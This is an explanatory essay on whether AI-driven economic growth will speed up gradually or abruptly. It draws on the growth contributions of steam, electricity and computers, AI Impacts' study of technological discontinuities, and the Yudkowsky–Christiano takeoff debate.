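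Whether the world economy grows 10 percent a year before it grows 30 percent depends more on the length of the transition than on the final speed. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts a change within five years to an economy that doubles every month or faster. Going from 3 percent annual growth to monthly doubling means multiplying the continuous growth rate by about 280. If that increase were spread evenly over five years, the rate would roughly triple every year. Growth would then spend only about one year between 10 and 30 percent, so either outcome would be possible. If the acceleration were slow at first and steeper later, growth could skip that range.

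The two readings of history differ mainly in the time between 10 and 30 percent growth, which is about 12 years on the smooth curve and one year or less with Hanson's next mode. They differ less on where growth is ultimately heading because, as Roodman points out, a series of ever faster modes would also end in a singularity if it continued.

Signs of a new growth mode might appear before total output speeds up. On Hanson's account, the faster process starts as a small part of the old economy and grows at its own rate until it dominates. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. In 1800, the journals would have been a better clue to industrial growth than total output was. Perhaps there will be similar early signs with AI, but many small things grow quickly and then stop, and Hanson notes that nearly all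 such processes slow down as they run into the limits of the wider economy.

### Countries that grew faster

Individual countries have grown faster than the world economy ever has. Japan's economy grew by roughly 10 percent a year in the 1960s, and China's grew by about 14 percent in 2007. Both were catching up with richer countries, which the world as a whole can't do, and Japan's growth slowed as it closed the gap.

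These cases do show that an economy can build roads, factories and power stations fast enough for output to grow at 10 percent for years. This is some evidence that physical construction alone would not keep growth below 10 percent, but little evidence about whether it would keep growth below 30 percent.

The countries that have exceeded 30 percent are even less like the world in an AI takeoff. Guyana's growth skipped the range from 10 to 30 percent, rising from about 5 percent in 2019 to more than 40 percent in 2020, after a large offshore oil field began producing. But Guyana has fewer than a million people, and foreign companies supplied most of the equipment and expertise. No oil discovery could transform the world economy the way one field transformed Guyana's very small one.

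Recovery from war can produce even higher growth rates. Libya's output roughly halved during the civil war of 2011 and grew by more than 80 percent in 2012, mostly because oil production resumed. Output was still below its pre-war level, so none of this growth would count under a rule that measures growth from the previous peak.

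## How did steam, electricity and computers affect growth?

Steam power contributed most to British growth in the middle of the 19th century. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) reports that even then the British economy grew by only about 2.4 percent a year. Britain was then the leading industrial economy and had nobody to catch up with, so it is a better comparison for the world economy than Japan in the 1960s or Guyana in 2020. The United States is also a better comparison in the 20th century, when electric motors and then computers spread through its economy.

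### Measuring one technology's share of growth

Economists usually estimate a technology's effect by growth accounting. They start with labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked, and split its growth into parts. A new technology can raise labour productivity because workers get more of the new equipment, or because the industry that supplies the equipment becomes more efficient. Its contribution is therefore

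*s* × (growth of the equipment per worker) + *w* × (growth of efficiency in supplying it)

where *s* is the share of national income that goes to the equipment's owners and *w* is the size of the supplying industry relative to the economy. Efficiency here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields.

How much a technology adds to growth depends on its share of national income as well as how fast its use grows. Between 1760 and 1800, British steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year, but steam engines accounted for only about 0.1 percent of national income, so this added about 0.004 percentage points to annual growth. Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker grew slightly more slowly, by 3.9 percent a year, but added 0.09 points because steam engines' share of income had risen to 2.2 percent.

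Growth accounting doesn't show how much slower growth would have been without a technology. Without steam engines, for example, mill owners would have bought more water wheels. Growth accounting also misses spillovers, the efficiency gains in industries that use the equipment, unless someone estimates them separately.

### Steam

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712. It burned so much coal that it made sense mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap and owners needed to pump out water. The engine that James Watt patented in 1769 used about 40 percent as much coal for the same work, but water power was still cheaper for most users. In 1800 Britain got about 35,000 horsepower from steam and 120,000 from water. Steam did not match water until 1830, but by 1870 it supplied nine times as much power. Even then, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power,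 while farms and most services used hardly any.

Better steam engines depended on later inventions. High-pressure steam saved a lot of coal, and the owners of Cornish tin mines adopted it early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive there. It became economical for textile mills elsewhere only in the early 1840s, when the Lancashire boiler was introduced. Physicists did not work out why high pressure helped until around 1850, and engineers then put much more effort into it. A horsepower of steam cost a typical mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 by 1870.

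Crafts estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth from 1760 to 1800, and 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points from 1830 to 1850 and 0.38 from 1850 to 1870, then fell to 0.21. More than two-thirds of the peak figure came from railways, a new use of steam. The peak came about 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent and around 140 years after Newcomen's engine.

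These figures leave out spillovers, but Crafts doubts that including them would change the conclusion for the period before 1850, since inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) cites an estimate that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower if Watt had never improved the steam engine.

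### Electricity

According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. Printers were among the first customers. In 1889 they and publishers owned over a quarter of the electric motor capacity in American manufacturing. Like clothing and textile makers, they valued a clean source of power that kept machines running at a steady speed. Electricity was also often cheaper for anyone who needed only a little power, because small steam engines wasted fuel. Large factories mostly kept their steam engines.

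David (1990) reports that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to supply half. By 1929 the share was about 78 percent.

Most of the delay came from the design of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long iron shafts hanging from the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they often just replaced the steam engine with a large motor, which might drive more than a thousand looms through the old shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but didn't change the rest of the factory.

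Later, engineers divided the machines into groups with a motor for each group. The large gains came when they eventually gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them, instead of in rows under the shafts. Buildings could have one storey and lighter walls, since they no longer had to support tons of iron shafting. Workers could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

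But an old factory that still worked was usually worth keeping. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the slow spread of electric power in factories before the 1920s largely to this. Electricity prices fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17, and a good investment climate in the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new plants around electric motors.

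The effect was large in American manufacturing, where TFP had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. But TFP in the whole private economy rose by only 22 percent over the decade, or about 2 percent a year, because most people didn't work in factories and other sectors improved more slowly.

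Electricity doesn't fully explain the surge either. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the First World War, and by the early 1920s industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright think expensive labour pushed firms to hire more carefully and keep workers longer, which suited the new factories.

Estimates of electricity's contribution to growth vary more than those for steam. Crafts (2001) estimated 0.98 percentage points a year for 1919–29, but he deliberately chose assumptions that would raise the figure. In *Growth Accounting in Economic History*, Crafts and Woltjer (2021) estimated 0.37 points for the same decade, including estimated gains from redesigned factories.

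### Computers and the Solow paradox

The US Census Bureau received its first Univac, the first commercial computer in the United States, in 1951. Early buyers were mostly government agencies and large firms with huge numbers of records or calculations to process, such as insurers. The microchip followed in 1959 and made computers cheap enough for many other uses. But only about 8 percent of American households had a computer in 1984, and the share didn't reach half until about 2000.

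In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms were spending heavily on computers, but American labour productivity had grown by only 1.3 percent a year since 1974, down from 2.7 percent between 1950 and 1974. This mismatch became known as the Solow paradox.

Growth accounting largely resolves the paradox. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the US Federal Reserve, estimated how much information and communications technology (computers, software and telecoms equipment) contributed to productivity growth in American business. On their figures, as Crafts presents them, it added 0.68 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1990, half of the total. So the statistics already included the effect of computers, and growth was low because the rest of the economy had slowed down. Crafts suggests the real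 puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon, since computing was already contributing more than steam ever had.

From 1996 to 2001 the contribution rose to 1.79 percentage points, out of total productivity growth of 2.43 percent. This long-awaited boom ended within a decade.

The table uses Crafts and Woltjer's estimates, which cover all three technologies. The third column counts from 1712 for steam, 1882 for electricity and 1951 for computing.

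| Technology | Period | Years since first practical version | Added to labour productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1760–1830 | 48–118 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–1870 | 118–158 | 0.30 |
| | 1870–1910 | 158–198 | 0.31 |
| Electricity (US) | 1899–1919 | 17–37 | 0.10 |
| | 1919–1929 | 37–47 | 0.37 |
| | 1929–1941 | 47–59 | 0.20 |
| Computing (US) | 1974–1995 | 23–44 | 0.77 |
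| | 1995–2004 | 44–53 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 53–61 | 0.64 |

Only the figure for electricity in 1919–29 includes spillovers. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, but nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points a year to the early computing figures, so it doesn't explain why they are higher than the figures for steam.

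A more important reason for the difference is that computers became cheaper much faster, by around 20 percent a year. Crafts lists slow falls in equipment prices among the causes of the delays, along with incremental improvement and the time firms need to reorganise, according to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from the way statisticians measure productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) call their version of this argument the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to invest in new procedures, training and in-house software. The national accounts miss much of the value of these investments because firms don't sell them. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and later rises steeply, like the letter J.

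Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. One year it moves 10 of them from production to redesigning the business around a new technology. The firm now sells 90 units with the same 100 workers, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But the redesign is worth 10 units, so the workers produced as much as before. The next year all 100 return to production, and the redesigned firm makes 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28 percent, from 90 to 115, though output is only 15 percent higher than at the start. Part of that 15 percent is the ordinary return on the earlier investment. Because statisticians never counted the investment, they will mistake this return for a gain in efficiency.

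Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that American TFP was about 16 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, once they included the hidden investment that went with computers. That error built up over decades, so it made little difference to growth in most single years. Annual errors can be larger when firms invest very fast. *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras* (Crafts 2003) describes work finding that technology in postwar British and German manufacturing improved about 2 percentage points a year faster than measured TFP, mainly because the costs of adjusting to new equipment held down measured TFP.

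A J-curve could also change the result of the 10-before-30 test. Suppose AI raises true growth to 12 percent in one year and 30 percent in the next. If firms put 3 percent of their output in the first year into reorganisation that statisticians don't count, and none in the second, measured growth would be 8.6 percent and then 34 percent. The takeoff would fail the test on official figures despite passing on true growth, so a narrow fail might only reflect uncounted investment.

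### Gradual effects, but small ones

Steam, electricity and computers all had paying customers for decades before they had their largest effects on growth. If AI follows the same pattern, a gradual takeoff is more likely, because people will be selling AI profitably in many industries, and it will be adding noticeably to growth, well before its effects peak.

Steam's contribution to growth rose from 0.02 percentage points a year in 1800–30 to 0.20 in 1830–50, the steepest rise in the record. This tenfold increase took about a generation, which is far too slow for growth to skip the range from 10 to 30 percent.

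The histories of steam, electricity and computing also don't support the idea that growth will reach 10 percent at all. The highest estimates of their peak contributions to growth are 0.38 percentage points for steam, 0.98 for electricity and 1.79 for computing. If all three peaks had happened at once, they would have added a little over 3 points, enough to raise today's growth from about 3 percent to roughly 6 percent.

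Several forecasts of AI's effect on growth are based on comparisons with earlier technologies, and they are far below both 10 and 30 percent a year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects more than a dozen forecasts. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI will add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it resembles electricity in 1920s Europe, and 0.8 points if it resembles the American computer boom. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add about 1.5 points a year over ten years, which it describes as similar to the boost from the electric motor and the personal computer.

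It is therefore inconsistent to cite the slow spread of electricity as a reason to expect a gradual takeoff while ignoring how little electricity raised growth. If AI followed the same pattern, there would be no takeoff of either kind. Someone who expects growth of 30 percent has to believe that AI will eventually be very different from these technologies, and then needs a separate reason to think that it will resemble them in its early years. One possible reason is that early AI systems can do only some of the work in most jobs, so they help workers much as computers did, and the difference would appear only as AI took over the rest. But none of the three technologies went through that change, so their history can't be used to estimate how long it would take.

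### Does AI replace labour in a new way?

The usual argument for treating AI differently is that earlier machines still needed people. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) writes in *AI and the Economy* that earlier machines mostly replaced physical effort and made human thinking more useful, but AI increasingly replaces the thinking too. He calls AI "synthetic labor".

In Asterisk's debate on explosive growth, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu argues that electricity and computers didn't make growth accelerate because they automated small parts of production, and firms had to make many expensive changes at the same time to benefit from them. AI that could do everything a person can do might take over many tasks at once.

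The economist Matt Clancy isn't convinced that this is new. Machines have already replaced dockworkers, assembly line workers and the human "computers" who did calculations by hand. Those workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do, and American output per person kept growing at around 2 percent a year. Clancy expects this pattern to continue unless automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

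In growth accounting, the earlier technologies contributed little because their weights, or shares of national income, were small. In the late 1990s the stock of computer hardware in the United States grew by about 36 percent a year, but hardware earned only 1.8 percent of national income, so this added 0.65 percentage points to annual growth. Labour has a much larger weight, which Crafts puts at 0.6 in his accounts of British growth.

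Suppose AI could do any work that people do, and the amount of AI labour grew by 36 percent a year while the number of human workers stayed the same. When AI made up 1 percent of all labour, it would add about 0.2 points to growth. At 10 percent of all labour it would add about 2 points, and at a third about 7, bringing world growth to 10 percent. Going from 1 percent to a third would take about 13 years. On these numbers, growth would then level off at around 25 percent and never reach 30 percent.

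This rough calculation assumes that no task still needs a person. If some tasks do, growth could stay much lower. It also assumes that the supply of AI labour grows smoothly. If a new system suddenly let millions of existing chips do the work of capable people, AI's share of all labour could jump within a year, and so could growth.

### How fast is AI spreading?

AI has reached people faster than the earlier technologies did. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who survey working-age Americans, found that just over half used generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT launched. Only about 20 percent used a personal computer three years after IBM introduced its first one in 1981. Electric motors took more than three decades to supply half of the power in American factories.

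These comparisons are biased in AI's favor, though. A personal computer cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Many people also use AI only occasionally. According to Cunningham's summary of a 2025 study for the European Central Bank, 75 percent of large firms in the euro area used AI, but fewer than a quarter of employees used it regularly.

The best measure for this purpose would be the share of work that firms have reorganised around AI, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of it. The Future Skills Centre's *Artificial intelligence and employment* concludes that AI's adoption rate is unlikely to differ much from the historical pattern. Goldman Sachs uses a rule of thumb that productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when about half of businesses have adopted the technology. By that rule, the AI boom would begin around 2032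 if the breakthrough was the 2012 advances in image recognition, or around 2042 if it was ChatGPT.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for treating AI as one more general-purpose technology. They claim that its economic effects will take decades. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

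Narayanan and Kapoor treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate steps. A better model can appear overnight, but a hospital still has to find out where the model makes mistakes, change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people and institutions set the speed of the later steps, and that firms can often learn what works only by trying it. They expect adoption to be slowest where errors are most dangerous. They also doubt that AI has spread unusually fast. They point to a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of Americans had used generative AI, but which implied that it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

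Sufficiently capable AI might avoid much of this delay. If an AI system could use the same software, read the same emails and attend the same meetings as an office worker, a firm could hire it without reorganising. That may not achieve much by itself, since early electric factories also swapped the steam engine for a motor without reorganising, and they gained little. But power was a small part of a factory's costs, while wages are more than half of the costs of the whole economy, so a cheap substitute for workers could matter a great deal even if firms used it poorly at first.

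Capable AI could also help with the reorganisation, by rewriting old software or training staff, and new firms could build their business around it from the start. AI seems less likely to speed up regulators, or customers who want to deal with a human. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore seems strongest for medicine, law and government, and weaker for industries such as software, where a new firm can compete without needing approval. However, a few fast-improving industries wouldn't be enough to raise economic growth to 10 percent a year. American manufacturing improved remarkably fast in the 1920s, but the economy as a whole still grew at an ordinary pace.

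A different reply is that AI could speed up invention. *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) argues that the most important result of the industrial revolution was a new "method of invention", which raised the long-run rate of technological progress, and that AI could do the same by making research more productive. The IMF (2025) also describes AI as both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. This is a good reason to expect larger effects than steam or electricity had on their own. But the earlier change in how people invented things was also gradual. Crafts and Woltjer estimate that the British economy grew 1.2 percent a year from 1760 to 1800, 1.6 percent from 1800 to 1830 and 2.3 percent from 1830 to 1860.

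Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies very gradually. On his view, steam, electricity and computers are a reasonable guide to AI while it remains a tool. If AI comes to replace human labour in most areas, he thinks the closest precedents would instead be the start of agriculture and the industrial revolution. Of these two accelerations in growth, only the start of agriculture may have skipped a stage.

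## How often does a technology jump far ahead of its past trend?

Steam, electricity and computers all improved for decades before they did much for growth. Other inventions broke earlier records by an enormous margin as soon as they worked. AI Impacts collected such cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) to see how likely AI is to do the same. The investigation covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including the height of buildings and the strength of chess programs.

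The researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions to find inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump. They then looked for measures with usable historical data for each invention. For the cotton gin, they used the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day.

They define a discontinuity as a single step in performance that is worth many years of earlier progress. To measure one, they divide the improvement by the earlier yearly rate and subtract the years that passed. In their example, a technology at 600 units has been gaining 2 units a year, and five years later a new version reaches 800. The 200-unit gain is worth 100 years of progress, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They count discontinuities above 10 years and call those above 100 years large. They call a discontinuity robust if they judge that the earlier trend was clear enough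 for the new point to fall well outside it.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years. The researchers found 88 discontinuities in all, from 63 events. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, and the other 53 caused smaller or less certain ones.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
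| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
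| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature for conducting electricity without resistance | 140 |

Some famous inventions did not cause a jump. Penicillin, for example, caused no jump in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, where the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare with AlexNet, a system from 2012.

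### How a telegraph cable gained 2,000 years

Until 1858, every message between Europe and North America went by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* (2020) measures speed for a 140-character message, and the length matters because the first cable was very slow. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) reports that Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours, partly because operators had to confirm and repeat the weak signals. One engineer tried a higher voltage, which destroyed the insulation after 400 messages.

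Round numbers give a result close to AI Impacts' figure. The Queen's message took about ten minutes a word, so a 140-character message of roughly 25 words would have taken about four hours. The ends of the cable were about 1,700 nautical miles apart, which makes the speed about 425 knots. Suppose the fastest steamships made 13 knots and had been gaining 0.2 knots a year. The cable was 412 knots faster, a gap that would have taken steamships 2,060 years to close at that rate.

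But small changes to the inputs change the result greatly. President Buchanan's reply to the Queen had 149 words and took ten hours to send. At that speed, the same calculation gives about 5,000 years. If ships had instead improved by a constant 1.5 percent a year, which is about the same rate at first, they would have reached 425 knots in about 230 years. All these figures are above a century, so the cable was a large jump on this measure, but the exact number is unreliable.

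On other measures there was no jump. At ten minutes a word, a message of 1,400 words would have taken more than nine days, and a fast ship could have carried it in about the same time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies how much information a line can carry per second by how far it can carry it. That measure shows no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. (A later note on the page admits to uncorrected errors but says they probably don't change this conclusion.)

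The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed within six weeks, and a lasting connection wasn't made until 1866. Faster news then affected several markets, but national output didn't jump. British growth stayed modest even with the railways.

### Bombs, ships and a long flight

The case of nuclear weapons depends much less on how the earlier trend is drawn. Over roughly 1,100 years, chemical explosives went from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful, doubling about every 550 years. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight in TNT. At the earlier rate, reaching that level from the best chemical explosive would have taken about 11 more doublings, or some 6,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) estimates around 7,000 years, and other ways of drawing the trend still give more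 than 3,000.

The researchers think the main cause was the huge gap between the energy in chemical reactions and in nuclear ones, rather than the chain reaction itself. This makes the bomb a slightly different example from Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. A chain reaction explains why the pile started working so abruptly, but not why the bomb was thousands of times more powerful than TNT.

The atomic bomb also doesn't appear to have made explosive power suddenly cheap. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. AI Impacts estimates that an additional atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including the Manhattan Project. This comparison understates the cost of conventional bombs, because the TNT price covers only the explosive. Nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy almost at once, but they did not make any country's economic output jump.

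The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it compared the ship with British warships. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the warship trend if that trend was exponential, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic, which fits the warships better. The ship had no visible effect on national output. It lost money for years, and its main later success was laying the 1866 telegraph cable.

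The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, took about 16 hours in a modified bomber. At 106 knots, it was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Planes had been faster than ships for some time, but they couldn't carry enough fuel to cross the ocean. Once they could, all their earlier gains in speed shortened the crossing at once. Airspeed itself did not jump in 1919. In airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years' progress at the previous rate, a 19-year jump in 1956. The 1919 flight carried two men and had no measurable effect on economic output, and passengers kept crossing by ship.

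### The first aeroplanes were not much use

The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 did something no machine had done before, but powered flight had almost no effect on the economy for years. The first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour and at first flew only a few hundred feet. Airlines came only after many improvements to range, reliability and comfort.

This seems to be the usual pattern. A later AI Impacts post, *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, claims that the first version of a major invention is almost always terrible. Inventors tend to sacrifice everything else to make something work at all. The 1919 bomber, for example, could give up carrying bombs to gain range. The first laser wasn't very useful either, even though lasers had a physical advantage over other light sources at least as large as the atomic bomb's advantage over TNT.

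Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception in the post. The author explains that the Manhattan Project had good reason to skip the useless prototype because it was working in a hurry and in secret, with extremely scarce materials. One commenter objects that the Hiroshima bomb *was* the crude prototype, since it was heavy and inefficient, yet it still far outdid every conventional bomb. The author grants this but points out that the bomb used something like a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium. A laser cost little to build, so people could afford to make a bad one first.

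Training a leading AI system is also expensive, which makes AI look a bit more like the atomic bomb. But AI companies can train small, cheap versions before they pay for a large one, an option the Manhattan Project did not have.

### Which measures jump?

Jumps were most common in trends that measured just one desirable feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, such as the amount of cotton cleaned per person per day. They averaged 0.3 jumps each, none of them large.

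That is encouraging for people who expect gradual economic effects, since customers pay for performance as a whole. However, six trends is a small sample, and ships and tall structures alone account for at least half of the jumps in product features. People sometimes build a very tall tower simply because they want one, and it's not obvious what this tells us about AI.

Progress also often changed speed after a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Of the 38 trends, 15 sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those 15 at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. If that holds for AI, a sudden improvement would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward rather than a return to the old trend.

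### Why the study gives no base rate

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years. That works out to about a 1 percent chance of a large jump in any given decade, though this figure may not apply to AI.

But the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. They may also have missed some jumps, which would bias the figures downward, because they studied only part of the history of some trends. The average also depends heavily on whether a trend includes thousands of years of slow ancient progress. The ten events are not all independent, since four of them are faster ways to get something across the Atlantic. Crossing speed is also an odd thing to measure, because a new method doesn't register until it can cover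 the whole distance.

### A small jump in output would be enough

A takeoff could fail the 10-before-30 test without a jump as large as those in the table. Suppose world output has been growing by 3 percent a year and then grows by 30 percent. Output would grow as much in that year as it used to in about nine, so by AI Impacts' method the jump is a discontinuity of about eight years, which is too small to count. A year in which output doubled would be a discontinuity of about 22 years. To match a hundred-year jump, output would have to grow about twentyfold in a single year.

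So even if hundred-year jumps are rare, that is weak evidence about whether growth could skip from 3 percent to 30. Judging by past technologies, such a skip is unlikely because output is the sum of thousands of goods and services. If people spend 0.1 percent of their income on sending messages, and messages become free overnight, the immediate saving is only about 0.1 percent of output, however many centuries of progress in message speed the new cable represents. To raise growth to 30 percent, a technology has to affect a large share of the economy quickly, and none of the ten events did.

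### Do earlier versions matter?

Christiano argues that takeoff will be gradual because a slightly worse version of any powerful AI will come first and have almost as large an effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky accepts that earlier versions usually exist but denies that they usually matter. He says that none of the Wright brothers' prototypes was a slower-flying aeroplane, and that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

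Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Christiano replies that Yudkowsky overestimates this jump. He says that such jumps happen when a field moves from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that even this one amounted to only a few years of progress. By the time AI could transform the world, he expects companies to have spent trillions of dollars on research, leaving few easy improvements to find. He says he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

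Nuclear weapons fit Christiano's explanation quite well. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before the bomb, even physicists generally didn't think it was possible, so nobody had been spending money on gradual improvements. But the same history should worry him a little, because even after heavy spending has used up the easy improvements that people know to look for, someone could still discover a new method that would already have been extremely valuable.

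The first aeroplanes are harder to assign to either side. Yudkowsky is right that no half-working aeroplane was earning money before 1903, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't earn much either. The economic effects came gradually from its successors. For Christiano's prediction about output, it doesn't matter whether the slow period comes before the breakthrough or after it.

### Choosing the measure in hindsight

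Yudkowsky also complains that people can always make a jump look gradual afterwards. Whatever happens, he expects "some way to look over the development history" that makes it seem unsurprising. In a comment that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reproduces, he compares this to a shell game in which an AI's abilities jump, someone points to a smoother trend underneath, and then they tell us to expect the abilities themselves to be smooth next time.

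He was joining a discussion of language models. One commenter, Matthew Barnett, had pointed out that perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, mostly fell along the existing trend as OpenAI released its GPT models. Another, Gwern, replied that a model's perplexity is almost no guide to what the model will be able to do. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that we can extend the line on the graph but don't know which point on it matters.

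Christiano answers that he is happy to predict gradual change in things people care about, such as AI revenue, the jobs AI does or its scores on current benchmarks. He says Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thinks these are the wrong ones. This seems fair, but it only helps if they agree on a measure before the event.

The telegraph was 2,000 years ahead of its past trend if we measure the speed of a short message, but not ahead at all if we measure the capacity of the line. People can therefore make history look either abrupt or smooth by choosing a measure after the event. The 10-before-30 test avoids this problem because its measure and thresholds are set in advance, though people can still object that world output is the wrong measure.

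Another way to avoid being surprised is to follow more than one technology. The dispute in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* is essentially about whether the main improvements will come from existing AI systems or from new ones that improve faster. In 1910, nobody could have predicted the first nonstop transatlantic flight, in 1919, from a graph of ocean liner speeds. If someone had graphed how far aeroplanes could fly, that would have been much more useful.

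## Why would profitable AI come before transformative AI?

A graph of how much customers pay for AI might be the equivalent of a graph of how far aeroplanes can fly. Christiano expects AI companies' earnings to climb gradually and become enormous before anyone builds a system that could transform the world.

Christiano expects a slightly worse version of any powerful AI to come first because it is easier to build. That version would already be very valuable, so investors would pay for it as soon as someone could build it.

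Yudkowsky and Christiano reproduce a passage of the essay about a company that could raise $100 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano thinks someone would almost certainly have profited by raising half as much six months earlier to train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would have had "6 months of absurd profits". The same argument applies to each earlier, less capable AI, back to products that are only useful.

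This investment also makes later jumps less likely, because it uses up the easy improvements. Christiano expects individual AI projects to jump ahead often as they adopt tricks they had missed, but he doesn't expect the leading projects to. He says he is surprised when research produces something worth much more than it cost.

A newcomer could still overtake the leaders by improving faster. Christiano bets that it would start selling while its product was still slightly worse than theirs, instead of waiting until it was far ahead. So far, the AI company Anthropic fits this pattern. It earned only $41 million in 2023, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and by 2026 it was earning more than OpenAI. It sold its models throughout, so others could see it catching up.

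### Where the argument could fail

The weakest step is the claim that a slightly worse AI would be almost as valuable. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the chimpanzee, which has most of a human's brain machinery but has made no progress toward reaching the Moon. If AI just short of transformative were like a chimpanzee in this way, nobody would pay much for it.

Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimps for their ability to develop technology, while AI companies try to make every system as useful as possible. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. Its sales leap when it finally sets one up, but only because it ignored an obvious way to make money for years. AI companies are unlikely to ignore improvements they know how to make. This argument is less reassuring about abilities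 that nobody yet knows how to build, since customer demand doesn't guarantee that anyone will work out how.

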